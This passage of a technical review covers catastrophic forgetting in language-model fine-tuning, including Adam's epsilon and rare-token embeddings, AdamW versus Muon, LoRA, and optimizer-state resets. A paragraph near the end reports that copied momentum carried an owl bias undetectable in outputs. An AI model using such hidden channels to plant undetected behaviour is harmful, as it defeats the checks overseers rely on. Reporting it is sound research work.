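To find out which weight changes cause forgetting, Han and colleagues divided each model into the input embeddings, the output embeddings and the body between them. They grouped the weights in each part by typical gradient size, then repeated the training with one group frozen at its pretrained values to see whether the model forgot less. The models had 160 million to 1.4 billion weights and trained on 40 million tokens of Korean, with no old text mixed in. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English and computer code.

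They then left all weights trainable and raised epsilon from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output layer only. The table shows the percentage of forgetting each change removed and, in brackets, how it affected the amount the model learned from the Korean text. "Small" gradients are below $10^{-6}$, and "large" ones are between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$.

| Model | Output embeddings with small gradients frozen | Body weights with large gradients frozen | Epsilon raised for output layer |
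|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4 (+5.2) | 56.3 (−40.7) | 43.8 (+10.9) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0 (+4.4) | 26.8 (−36.3) | 67.9 (+5.4) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 (+0.1) | 57.0 (−13.5) | 48.1 (+0.4) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 (+2.0) | 43.8 (−23.8) | 44.8 (+2.2) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 (+1.6) | 25.5 (−1.0) | 39.4 (+1.8) |

Freezing the input embeddings with small gradients made almost no difference to forgetting. Freezing the body weights with small gradients also made almost no difference, although there were few of them. Freezing as many body weights as output weights, starting from the smallest gradients, removed 0.4% to 12.3% of the forgetting.

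The body still accounts for much of the forgetting. In three of the five models, freezing its large-gradient weights prevented more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings did, but usually also greatly reduced learning. The paper's subtitle locates catastrophic forgetting in the output embeddings, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The results show that freezing the output embeddings reduces forgetting with little loss of learning, because the weights of absent tokens contribute little to the new task.

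Raising epsilon also worked in two larger models, removing 60% of the forgetting in Pythia-6.9B and 65% in Pythia-12B, though both had forgotten little with the default epsilon, with a rise in loss of about 0.1. After longer training, on 400 million tokens of code, Pythia-410M's loss on old text had risen by 1.27, and the higher epsilon prevented 56% of that rise. In a separate test, Pythia-6.9B was trained on mathematics with a little old text mixed in. Its average score across five benchmarks fell by 3.2 points with the default epsilon and 0.5 points with $10^{-5}$.

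Methods other than changing epsilon can also limit updates to rare tokens. Freezing the output embeddings of tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences gave similar results, as did updating an output embedding only when its token appeared in the batch. On Qwen, cutting the learning rate of the embeddings to a tenth removed 67.5% of the forgetting. Less selective methods reduced learning more. A penalty on moving any weight away from its pretrained value removed 64% of Qwen's forgetting but also reduced learning by 15%.

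LoRA normally leaves the output layer frozen, which protects rare tokens. When Han and colleagues also trained that layer in a LoRA run on Qwen, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82. Raising Adam's epsilon for the layer removed 91% of that.

### How far the arithmetic goes

The 0.1% figure describes a single step with a fixed gradient and does not predict how far a rare token will move over a whole run. Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different $\varepsilon$*, tested this on small language models trained from scratch, tracking the output embedding of one token that occurred four times in the training text. Kyo recorded the token's gradients at the default epsilon and calculated how far the same gradients would have moved the embedding with an epsilon of $10^{-4}$. In three runs with the standard softmax loss, the calculated distance was 1.6% to 2.8% of the distance the embedding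 moved at the default epsilon. When Kyo trained with the higher epsilon, the embedding moved 12% to 14% as far as it had at the default.

Feedback probably explains part of the gap. If a token's score falls more slowly, its probability stays higher, so the gradient pushing it down stays larger. A simulation that included this feedback matched the actual movement almost exactly in runs that slowed the embedding through its learning rate instead. The simulation did not match runs that raised epsilon for the whole model, so other effects must also matter there. The higher epsilon still cut the movement by a factor of about seven or eight.

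Some popular training code sets epsilon to $10^{-5}$ instead of the usual $10^{-8}$, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models. In Han and colleagues' experiments, using $10^{-5}$ on the output layer removed about 41% of the forgetting in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, nearly as much as $10^{-4}$ did. Two teams using the same data and learning rate could therefore get different amounts of forgetting because their training code has different default values of epsilon.

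Raising epsilon everywhere can slow learning or destabilize training. The OLMo 2 developers lowered epsilon from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ because the model then learned faster early in pretraining. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found that typical gradients shrank to around $10^{-8}$ in the largest model tested. Lowering epsilon to $10^{-15}$ improved that model's loss, and raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training diverge. The same epsilon can therefore have a stronger effect in a larger model.

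Muon does not scale each weight separately, so Han and colleagues exclude it from their explanation. But Muon runs usually still train the output layer with AdamW, so rare tokens may drift there in the same way.

### Repair after training

Undoing the drift after training hardly reduced forgetting. Han and colleagues subtracted various fractions of the absent tokens' shared movement from finished models. The best result in each of three models reversed between 0.7% and 4.6% of the forgetting. Subtracting all of the shared movement left forgetting about the same and damaged what the model had learned.

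The researchers' explanation is that other changes during training compensate for the drift, so removing only the drift leaves those changes with nothing to offset. When they kept only the shared movement in the absent tokens' embeddings and removed the rest, forgetting became 1.6 to 2.4 times as large, which suggests that some of the compensation is in the embeddings. They also looked for it in the model's body, but the result was inconclusive.

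Moving the entire model partway back toward its pretrained weights works better, since it shrinks the drift and the compensation together. On Qwen, in runs that included 1% old text, a small move reversed 11% of the forgetting and lost 1% of the new learning, while moving halfway back reversed 81% and lost 30%. Repairing the model after training therefore loses some of the new learning, which raising epsilon before training mostly did not.

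### Counting tokens before training

If absent tokens drive the forgetting, token counts should help predict it. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in a sample of old text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. Anyone with the tokenizer, the new data and a sample resembling the old text can calculate it without training a model.

| New data | Deficiency, Pythia tokenizer | Forgetting, Pythia-410M | Forgetting, Pythia-1.4B | Deficiency, Qwen tokenizer | Forgetting, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
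|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 | 0.056 | 50.6% | 0.026 |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 | 0.083 | 52.5% | 0.181 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 | 0.512 | 61.3% | 0.626 |

The ranking is right for all three models, but three kinds of data are a small test. The learning rates also differed, because the researchers chose the one at which each model learned most. Korean training used 0.0001, while the code runs used 0.00003. Training Pythia-410M on code at 0.0001 raised forgetting to 0.325, which reduces the gap between Korean and code from eightfold to twofold. Deficiency also did not predict the amount of forgetting well across models. Over ten combinations of model and data, the rank correlation was 0.60, below the researchers' preset target of 0.7.

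This drift can have effects that users notice. *Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?* (MiniMax, 2026) investigates a commercial chat model that could answer questions about a Chinese pop singer but often could not write his name. The token for his given name appeared in fewer than five post-training examples. Its output embedding changed sharply during supervised fine-tuning, while input embeddings barely changed. Across the vocabulary, 4.9% of output embeddings, including 29.7% of the Japanese ones, had a cosine similarity below 0.95 with their pretrained versions.

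MiniMax added about 500 synthetic conversations in which the model repeated lists covering the whole vocabulary. After that, no output embedding fell below the 0.95 mark, and the share of answers to one Japanese question that contained Russian characters fell from 47% to 1%. The company did not vary the optimizer, so its investigation supports the role of missing tokens and the output layer but does not test whether Adam contributed.

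### Unstable runs, instruction tuning and attention

Raising epsilon does little to reduce forgetting when the learning rate is too high. In Pythia-160M, the higher epsilon removed nearly three-quarters of the forgetting at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003. The model learned most at 0.0003, but at that rate its loss on old data rose by 3.1, and the higher epsilon made the forgetting 22% worse. The larger Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B also lost most of the benefit at high rates, with the higher epsilon removing less than 10% of their forgetting at 0.001. Switching off weight decay changed little.

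Results for Pythia-410M varied widely between random seeds. Over three seeds, raising epsilon removed 43.8% of the forgetting and increased learning by 10.9%. Over six seeds, it removed 32.7% of the forgetting, but learning fell by 7.0%. That fall is within this model's normal variation between runs, but it is uncertain whether raising epsilon makes this model forget less without also making it learn less. The runs with the smallest reductions in forgetting also tended to learn the least, so the weaker results look more like failed training than a tradeoff between retaining old knowledge and learning new material.

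The effect is much weaker when the new data use familiar words. Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, and on KoAlpaca, a Korean counterpart. Raising epsilon for the output layer reduced forgetting by 6% to 15% with Alpaca and by 30% to 43% with KoAlpaca. With Alpaca, freezing the feed-forward layers in the body reduced forgetting by 28% to 45%, but also reduced learning by 4% to 15%. In further Alpaca runs, raising epsilon for the body reduced forgetting by about a third in both models tested. Qwen still learned almost as much, but Pythia-1.4B learned 6.7% less. Old and new tasks both use the body weights, so slowing changes to those weights can interfere with both.

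Attention layers, which let the model combine information from different positions in a text, may contribute separately to forgetting. With KoAlpaca, freezing them removed 43% of the forgetting in Pythia-410M and 30% in Pythia-1.4B, with almost no loss of learning. Raising epsilon for the output layer removed 30% and 33%, respectively. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports severe disruption in 15% to 23% of the attention heads in lower layers. But freezing attention also changes the hidden states that reach the output layer, which changes the pushes on rare tokens, so the two effects may overlap. Comparing runs that freeze only the rare tokens' output embeddings with runs that also freeze attention would show how much freezing attention adds.

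## Using the same optimizer in pretraining and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually causes less forgetting when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining. Liu and colleagues found this for both AdamW and Muon in small language models and called it optimizer-model consistency. Other studies support the finding for models pretrained with Adam or AdamW, which include most open models. The evidence is mixed for models pretrained with Muon.

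### Matched and mismatched fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2-small (about 123 million weights) on 8 billion tokens of web text, once with AdamW and once with Muon. They then fine-tuned each model with AdamW, Muon and SGD on mathematics (MetaMathQA), instructions (Alpaca) and code (Magicoder). They measured forgetting by the loss on held-out web text. For AdamW and Muon, they tried four or five learning rates per dataset, tested both intermediate and final checkpoints, and drew a learning-forgetting frontier from all the results.

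In all six combinations of base model and dataset, the optimizer used in pretraining gave the best frontier. This suggests that the benefit comes from using the same optimizer in both stages, because if Muon always caused more forgetting than AdamW, it would have done worse on both base models.

SGD forgot much more than the optimizer used in pretraining when both learned the same amount in fine-tuning. However, these runs used an unusual version of SGD that rescales each layer's update to a fixed average size. Plain SGD would hardly change a layer with tiny gradients, so it might forget a different amount.

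The same team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MetaMathQA for one epoch and measured forgetting by scores on general benchmarks. AdamW, the optimizer used in pretraining, again gave the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting. They had no suitable Muon-pretrained model of that size, so this experiment tests the claim only for a model pretrained with AdamW.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, used the same model and 100,000 examples from the same dataset. They report each method at the learning rate that was best for the new task:

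| Method | Mathematics (GSM8K), % | Five commonsense tests, average % |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | not reported | 63.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, Adam | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, Muon | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6 | 56.9 |

With full fine-tuning, Muon taught the model less mathematics and cost it more commonsense accuracy, so the extra forgetting bought no extra learning.

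The penalty for switching optimizers varied by task. When Qu and colleagues trained on code, Muon scored about one point lower than Adam on new programming problems, but when they trained on general instructions, the two tied. On mathematics and code, Muon also turned the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far from their pretrained direction as Adam did, measured by cosine distance, while on general instructions it turned them less than Adam did. It is still unknown why some tasks are more sensitive to the switch than others.

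Qu and colleagues also pretrained two models of 561 million weights, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned each on Wikipedia text with both optimizers. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on held-out Wikipedia text. In the Muon-pretrained model, perplexity fell to 71.6% of its starting value with Muon and 73.9% with Adam. In the Adam-pretrained model, it fell to 71.0% with Adam and 71.9% with Muon. Each model therefore learned the new text better with the optimizer used to pretrain it, though this test did not measure forgetting.

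### How an optimizer shapes activations

Liu and colleagues trace the effect to the way each optimizer limits the size of its steps. They describe an optimizer as choosing, among all steps up to a certain size, the one that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most:

$$D_t = \arg\min_{\|D\| \le R}\ \langle D, G_t\rangle$$

Here $D_t$ is the step (the change to a layer's weight matrix $W$), $G_t$ is the gradient, and $R$ is the size limit. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the results. Different ways of measuring size, called norms, give different optimizers. If size means the largest change to any single weight, the best step moves every weight by the full $R$ against the sign of its gradient, which is roughly what Adam does. If size means the most the step can stretch any vector, which is its largest singular value, the best step has every singular value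 equal to $R$, which is what Muon aims for.

Both norms belong to one family:

$$\|A\|_{\alpha,\beta} = \max_{x\neq 0} \frac{\|Ax\|_\beta}{\|x\|_\alpha}$$

The $\alpha \to \beta$ operator norm of a matrix is the most that the matrix can enlarge an input, with the input measured in the $\alpha$-norm and the output in the $\beta$-norm. Adam has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \infty$, and Muon has $\alpha = \beta = 2$. The 1-norm of a vector is the sum of its absolute values, the 2-norm is its ordinary length, and the ∞-norm is its largest absolute value.

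It follows from the definition that a layer's output obeys

$$\|Wx\|_\beta \le \|W\|_{\alpha,\beta}\,\|x\|_\alpha$$

Liu and colleagues argue from this that training with a given norm also keeps the layer's activations small, with inputs small in the $\alpha$-norm and outputs small in the $\beta$-norm. By this argument, Adam should produce inputs with a small 1-norm, which tend to be sparse, with a few large entries and many near zero. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same Euclidean length, but their 1-norms are 1 and 2.

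The measurements agree, with layer inputs much sparser in models trained with AdamW than in those trained with Muon. The team also built two optimizers from other pairs of norms. Inputs were sparser whenever $\alpha$ was 1, and outputs were sparser whenever $\beta$ was 1, which suggests that the norm, rather than some other feature of AdamW, causes the sparsity.

The weights differ too. If a matrix has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, its stable rank is

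$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

which is roughly the number of directions that carry much of its strength. Averaged over GPT-2's layers, it was 65.75 after pretraining with AdamW and 114.72 after pretraining with Muon.

### Why a matching update does less damage

Under the second-order approximation, a layer's contribution to forgetting depends on how much the update changes the layer's output on old text. Sparse inputs limit the harm from an Adam-like update because most of the changed weights multiply an input near zero.

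In this example, a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and its new-task gradient has 10,000 entries of equal size and random sign. An idealized Adam step moves every weight by $a$. An idealized Muon step needs a strength of about $11.8a$ in every direction to produce the same fall in new-task loss, as estimated from the gradient. The table shows how far each step moves the layer's output for two old inputs of length 1.

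| Old input | Adam-like step | Muon-like step |
|---|---|---|
| One nonzero entry | $10a$ | $11.8a$ |
| Spread over many entries, along the Adam-like step's strongest direction | about $20a$ | $11.8a$ |

Forgetting grows with the square of these distances, so the Adam-like step causes 28% less forgetting than the Muon-like step on the sparse input and almost three times as much on the spread-out one. A model pretrained with AdamW has more inputs like the sparse one.

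The advantage of the Muon-like step depends on old inputs aligning with the strongest direction of the Adam-like step. For a spread-out input in a random direction, the Adam-like step would move the output by only about $10a$. Some alignment is plausible because gradients are built from the layer's inputs on new text, which often resemble its inputs on old text.

Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem with four assumptions:

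- Forgetting in a layer equals half the average squared change in its output on old text.
- Updates and old inputs line up well enough that the inequality above is close to an equality for the best choice of norms.
- The new-task loss falls in proportion to the update, as the gradient predicts.
- Pretraining makes the layer's inputs about as small as possible in the optimizer's own $\alpha$-norm, and the fine-tuning optimizer does the same for the changes in output in its $\beta$-norm.

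They concede that the last assumption may be somewhat strong. Let $\alpha_1$ belong to the pretraining optimizer, and let $F(\alpha,\beta)$ be the forgetting that an optimizer with norms $\alpha$ and $\beta$ causes while reaching a given new-task loss. The theorem states that for any $\beta_2 \ge 2$,

$$F(\alpha_1, \beta_2) \le C \cdot \inf_{1\le\alpha\le\infty,\ 1\le\beta\le 2} F(\alpha,\beta)$$

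where the constant $C$ does not depend on the size of the layer. Its value is unspecified, so a mismatched optimizer could still forget, say, half as much. Only the input norm has to match, which means that SignSGD and Lion, two other sign-based optimizers, should also suit a model pretrained with AdamW. Fine-tuning with them would be a good test of the theory.

The theorem favors AdamW over Muon for a model pretrained with AdamW, but it does not establish that Muon beats AdamW for a model pretrained with Muon. The competing optimizers on its right-hand side have $\beta$ between 1 and 2, a range that includes Muon but not Adam, which has $\beta = \infty$.

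### Models pretrained with Muon

The experiments are also less consistent for Muon-pretrained models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned such models with Muon and AdamW on two mathematics datasets, a music dataset and Alpaca, and neither optimizer was consistently better. AdamW was consistently better on models pretrained with AdamW. Their sweep covered many model sizes and amounts of pretraining data, whereas Liu and colleagues tested a single Muon-pretrained model. Muon may therefore be the better choice for some Muon-pretrained models and not for others.

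Liu and colleagues also compared Muon and AdamW using each for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the Muon model had lower loss on every dataset, including 2.974 against AdamW's 3.010 on web text and 3.200 against 3.510 on MetaMathQA. After fine-tuning, Muon's frontier was much better on Alpaca and slightly better on code, but slightly worse on mathematics, where its initial advantage had been largest.

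The amount of pretraining also matters. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, AdamW models overtook Muon models earlier in pretraining when the models were larger. For fine-tuning on mathematics questions from StackMathQA, this happened at 320 tokens per weight in models of 30 million weights and at 10 in models of 600 million. A mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers can't explain AdamW's lead, because the comparison used whichever fine-tuning optimizer worked better for the Muon models. Ten tokens per weight is little by current standards, so if the trend continues, AdamW would produce the better base for fine-tuning at most practical scales, but this requires extrapolating far beyond 600 million weights to the models that companies release.

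Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how securely a model holds its predictions. Their margin-to-spread ratio compares the score $s$ of the correct token with the scores of the wrong ones:

$$\rho = \frac{s_{\text{correct}} - \text{mean}(s_{\text{wrong}})}{\text{sd}(s_{\text{wrong}})}$$

If the correct token scores 12 and the wrong tokens average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is (12 − 2) / 2 = 5. A higher ratio means the scores can withstand more random disturbance before wrong tokens overtake the correct one. In the trained models, Muon had the higher ratio after short pretraining and AdamW had it after long pretraining, which matches the direction of the reversal.

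They also prove a version of this for a single matrix that stores facts. After one training step, the ratio under ordinary gradient descent, divided by the ratio under Muon, rises with the number of facts per dimension and approaches $3\pi/8$, about 1.18. The proof covers gradient descent, not AdamW, and an advantage of at most 18% after one step is modest. The measurements in language models are better evidence, though they show only that the ratio and the frontier change in the same direction.

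Liu and colleagues propose a different reason for Muon's weaker results on mathematics: it memorizes examples before it learns their patterns. They trained GPT-2 models on 40 million tokens of web text, with the words shuffled in about half of the passages so that a model could complete those passages only by memorizing them. They gave each model 128 tokens from a training passage and checked whether it produced the next eight exactly.

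| Optimizer | Intact passages completed | Shuffled passages completed | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

Muon did best on the shuffled passages and worst on the intact ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the intact passages also came from the training data, so completing them exactly may involve memorization too. The experiment did not test reasoning or fine-tuning, and its link to the mathematics results remains a conjecture.

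### LoRA at one learning rate and at many

Qu and colleagues' results on Llama-2-7B are consistent with Biderman and colleagues' conclusion that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. With Adam, LoRA scored 2 points lower than full fine-tuning on mathematics and about 1 point higher on commonsense. Both groups compared the methods at the learning rates that were best for the new task.

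That comparison uses one point from each method's frontier, usually near the end where learning is highest and forgetting is worst. Full fine-tuning can go further in that direction, so it appears to forget more. Liu and colleagues found that, at smaller learning rates, full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B tended to learn more than LoRA and forget less. Both findings can be true because the first describes what happens when developers tune only for the new task, while the second describes what each method can achieve.

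Differences in learning rate can easily make comparisons of forgetting misleading. A LoRA update's rank is the number of directions in which it can change a matrix, and a higher rank normally allows more learning and more forgetting. In the Llama-2-7B comparison, however, the rank-64 run forgot more than the rank-256 run. The rank-256 run diverged at the highest learning rate, so its best result came from a lower one.

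Qu and colleagues held the learning rate fixed and found that forgetting with Adam rose steadily with LoRA rank. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rate when fine-tuning GPT-2 and found that higher ranks generally had better frontiers between learning and forgetting. Both results can hold if the extra learning at higher ranks outweighs the extra forgetting. Liu and colleagues say LoRA's frontier is worse because the product of two thin matrices generally can't form the update that their theory recommends for either AdamW or Muon.

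LoRA is more useful when the fine-tuning optimizer differs from the pretraining optimizer. Qu and colleagues found that it cut Adam's lead over Muon on mathematics from 4.3 points to 0.1. In the 561-million-weight models, it narrowed the gap between matched and mismatched optimizers by 39% after Muon pretraining and 78% after Adam pretraining. On the Muon-pretrained model, LoRA with Adam beat full fine-tuning with Adam. This benefit shrank at high ranks, where LoRA with Muon began to do worse on mathematics and forgot faster than LoRA with Adam.

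### How much more does Muon forget?

*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* compares optimizers at equal new-task loss. With Muon-type methods, nanoGPT (124 million weights) forgot 1.6 times as much as with AdamW, and Pythia-70M forgot 2.1 times as much. Each run lasted only 64 steps, and the researchers tried 11 learning rates per optimizer. The table gives the rise in loss on educational web text for AdamW and standard Muon, calculated from the reported losses.

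| New data | nanoGPT, AdamW | nanoGPT, Muon | Pythia-70M, AdamW | Pythia-70M, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Music | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Chat | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Most of the gap comes from code and mathematics. On music, nanoGPT forgot almost the same amount with both optimizers. The nanoGPT result for code is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 over three seeds for each optimizer.

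It is not entirely clear which optimizer pretrained these models. According to the method description, every run starts from the same AdamW-pretrained model. But the captions refer to models pretrained with each optimizer, and the starting losses differ slightly (3.142 for AdamW and 3.144 for Muon in nanoGPT), when they would be identical if every run started from the same model.

On either reading, little or none of the pretraining used Muon. The team started from released weights that predate Muon and continued training them on fewer than 400 million tokens. The comparison therefore favors AdamW. Repeating the test on models pretrained with Muon from the start would show how much of the gap comes from changing optimizers.

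Adding a sharpness-aware method to Muon removed only some of the difference. The best version, which computes an extra gradient at each step, reduced Muon's forgetting by 16% in nanoGPT but barely changed it in Pythia-70M.

### Advice for fine-tuning

The version of Muon used to pretrain Kimi K2 builds on the one developed for Moonlight, a smaller model. The Moonlight team found that a Muon-pretrained model did better when fine-tuned with Muon than with AdamW, which is a reason to fine-tune Kimi K2 with Muon too. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the team also found in the same work that Muon performed about as well as AdamW when fine-tuning another developer's public model, and left the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers for future research.

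Liu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning with an optimizer from the same family as the one used in pretraining. For models pretrained with Muon, though, they say that switching to AdamW may cause more forgetting, while staying with Muon may weaken learning on reasoning tasks. Li and colleagues found mixed results, so there is good reason to try both optimizers on these models. To fine-tune an Adam-pretrained model with Muon, Qu and colleagues suggest using LoRA at a moderate rank, with a learning rate tuned separately for Muon.

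Matching the pretraining optimizer can also be harder with Muon than with AdamW. Large training runs often split each weight matrix across several chips, but Muon needs the whole matrix to compute its step. Qu and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping a full copy of the model on every chip. Liu and colleagues used a public version of Muon that works with split matrices, so the difficulty depends on software support.

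## Keeping, resetting or reusing the optimizer's state

When a new training stage starts, Adam's two running averages either carry over from the previous stage or reset to zero. The choice changes the size and direction of the early steps. The difference fades over a long run, but a short fine-tuning run can end with most of the old average of squared gradients still in place. Some methods use these averages to protect earlier learning.

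### The first steps of one weight

Suppose a weight's gradients during pretraining were about 0.01 in size, and positive about as often as negative. Its average squared gradient is then about 0.0001, and its average gradient is close to zero. Fine-tuning using Adam with its default decay constants of 0.9 and 0.999 now gives the weight a steady gradient of 0.001.

After a reset, the weight first moves by the full learning rate, as at the start of any Adam run:

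$$\frac{\hat m_1}{\sqrt{\hat v_1}} = \frac{0.001}{\sqrt{0.001^2}} = 1$$

With the old state in place, the same gradient moves the weight by 1% of the learning rate:

$$\frac{0.9\times 0 + 0.1\times 0.001}{\sqrt{0.999\times 0.0001 + 0.001\times 0.001^2}} \approx \frac{0.0001}{0.01} = 0.01$$

Over the next few dozen steps, the average gradient comes to reflect the new data, and the step grows to about a tenth of the learning rate because the new gradient is about a tenth of the old typical gradient size.

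Keeping the state can also make steps longer. If the old gradients were around 0.001 and the new ones are 0.01, the steps grow to about five times the learning rate by the twentieth update. After a reset, they would stay equal to the learning rate. Keeping the state therefore slows the weights that had large gradients in the old stage and speeds up those that had small ones.

Learning-rate warmup limits the damage a reset can do. If the rate rises evenly over 100 steps, the first ten steps move a weight by a total of at most 0.55 times the peak rate, compared with 10 times without warmup. By the time the rate peaks, the optimizer's averages reflect 100 gradients from the new data. But warmup shortens every weight's steps by the same factor, so it does not restore the differences between weights that the reset erased.

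A reset has to include the step count. If the averages are set to zero but the count stays high, Adam no longer corrects them for starting at zero. Under a steady gradient, the first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate, and the twelfth is about 6.6 times.

### How long old averages last

Each step multiplies the old part of an average by its decay constant $\beta$, so after $n$ steps a fraction $\beta^n$ is left. The half-life is

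$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \beta}$$

| Decay constant | Half-life, steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.003% | almost nothing |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.6% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% | 37% |

The average gradient usually has a decay constant of 0.9, so it fades within a few dozen steps. The default constant for the average squared gradient is 0.999, but language-model pretraining often uses 0.95. After 100 steps, about 90% of the old average remains at 0.999, compared with less than 1% at 0.95.

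Large old gradients stay influential for longer than the table suggests. Suppose they were ten times the size of the new ones, so their squares were a hundred times larger. With a decay rate of 0.95, the old squares keep only 0.6% of their weight after 100 steps, but they would still make up over a third of the average and shorten the steps by about a fifth.

### Keeping or dropping the state in a long run

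Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, compared keeping the optimizer's state with resetting it on a model with 405 million weights. They pretrained the model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English text collection, then continued training on 40 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer one. The two runs' losses differed slightly at first but were similar by the end, and the researchers attributed the remaining difference to chance.

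This result is expected from the optimizer's decay constants and the length of the continued training. Each batch held about 2.3 million tokens, so the training took roughly 17,700 steps. The decay constants were 0.9 for the gradient average and 0.95 for the squared-gradient average, and at 0.95 that many steps is about 1,300 half-lives.

When the researchers reset the optimizer's state and left out warmup, loss on held-out text spiked and then recovered. They attributed the spike to the combination of the high starting learning rate, the reset and noisy gradients from the new data. After 50 billion tokens, models trained without warmup had forgotten about as much as those trained with warmups of up to 2% of training.

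Ibrahim and colleagues reset the state in all their other experiments, because developers rarely release a model's optimizer state with its weights. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) likewise describes the common workflow as importing a checkpoint without its AdamW averages.

### Short runs

Fine-tuning may last only a few hundred steps, often at the default constant of 0.999, so the result from the long run may not apply. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked at shorter periods or at other changes between stages.

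In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) trained very small networks to reconstruct two signals from a code of only two numbers, so the signals competed for space. Each network learned to favor one signal in one of two ways. In one group, the favored signal was always the clearer one. In the other, each signal was clear half the time, but errors on the favored signal counted for more. Both groups reached about the same accuracy. The researchers then trained both groups for ten updates in favor of the other signal, keeping Adam's state.

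| Training history | Error on new priority | Error on original priority |
|---|---|---|
| Favored signal always clear | 0.81 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.59 |
| Errors on favored signal weighted more | 0.82 → 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.48 |

Resetting Adam's state almost removed the difference between the groups. Swapping the groups' average squared gradients reversed the difference, while swapping their average gradients had little effect. By update 500, the groups had converged even when the old state was kept.

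The group that forgot more also learned more, and most of the difference came from longer steps. When the researchers equalized step length, the gap shrank by 84%. In this experiment, the old squared gradients acted largely like a hidden learning rate. Comparisons of kept and reset states, like any other comparisons of forgetting, therefore need to hold new learning equal.

In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) examined Adam's other average, the momentum, in language models. They trained models of 135 to 600 million weights for 600 updates to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then for 128 updates to sort news by topic, carrying over the whole Adam state. The constant for squared gradients was 0.99.

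They split the old-task loss into two parts. If $S$ is the set of old answers, such as the words for positive and negative, and $y$ is the correct one, then

$$-\log p(y\mid x) = -\log p(y\mid x, S)\; -\; \log p(S\mid x)$$

The first term is large when the model confuses the old answers with one another, and the second is large when it gives most of the probability to words other than the old answers. The second term rose in all 18 runs, and the first fell in 16. In three runs with Pythia-410M, the model got none of the old answers right when it could choose any word, but it still got 63% to 81% right when it could choose only between the two old answers.

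Momentum pushed the model toward this loss of old answers, but almost none of that effect came from the earlier task. In one run, the momentum inherited from sentiment training contributed 0.017 to the estimated rise in the second term. News gradients from 5 to 16 updates earlier contributed 3.38, and older news gradients contributed 1.84. The most recent news gradients reduced the rise by 0.65. Resetting momentum only when the task changes would have left nearly all of momentum's effect in place.

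Ruscio and colleagues also reset the momentum after 8, 32 or 64 updates of the news training, then trained for 32 more. Averaged over those three points, the reset lowered the final old-task loss in all six Adam runs they tried. For Pythia the average improvement was 0.127, but most of this apparent benefit came from learning less of the news task. At equal news-task loss, the reset runs were better by only 0.026 at one level of learning and worse by 0.004 at a higher level.

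Momentum can also carry a behavior that no test of the model would detect. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) fine-tuned small language models with LoRA on number sequences written by a model biased toward owls. He then copied only the momentum (the average gradient) into a matching run without the bias. This did not immediately change the receiving model's outputs, but over the next few updates its weights drifted away from those of an untouched copy, even though the new data had nothing to do with owls.

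The same stored difference made the model more inclined toward owls, less inclined, or neither, depending on the data used in later training. The three continuations tested were specially designed and lasted only 8 or 16 updates. The result shows that two checkpoints with identical outputs can develop differently, but it doesn't show that the effect is large in ordinary fine-tuning.

Elsewhere the state mattered little:

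- *MISA* (2025) presents a method that trains only some layers at a time. Keeping or clearing the state at each switch made no significant difference to the fine-tuning loss of LLaMA3-8B, and in pretraining, keeping it made the results worse.
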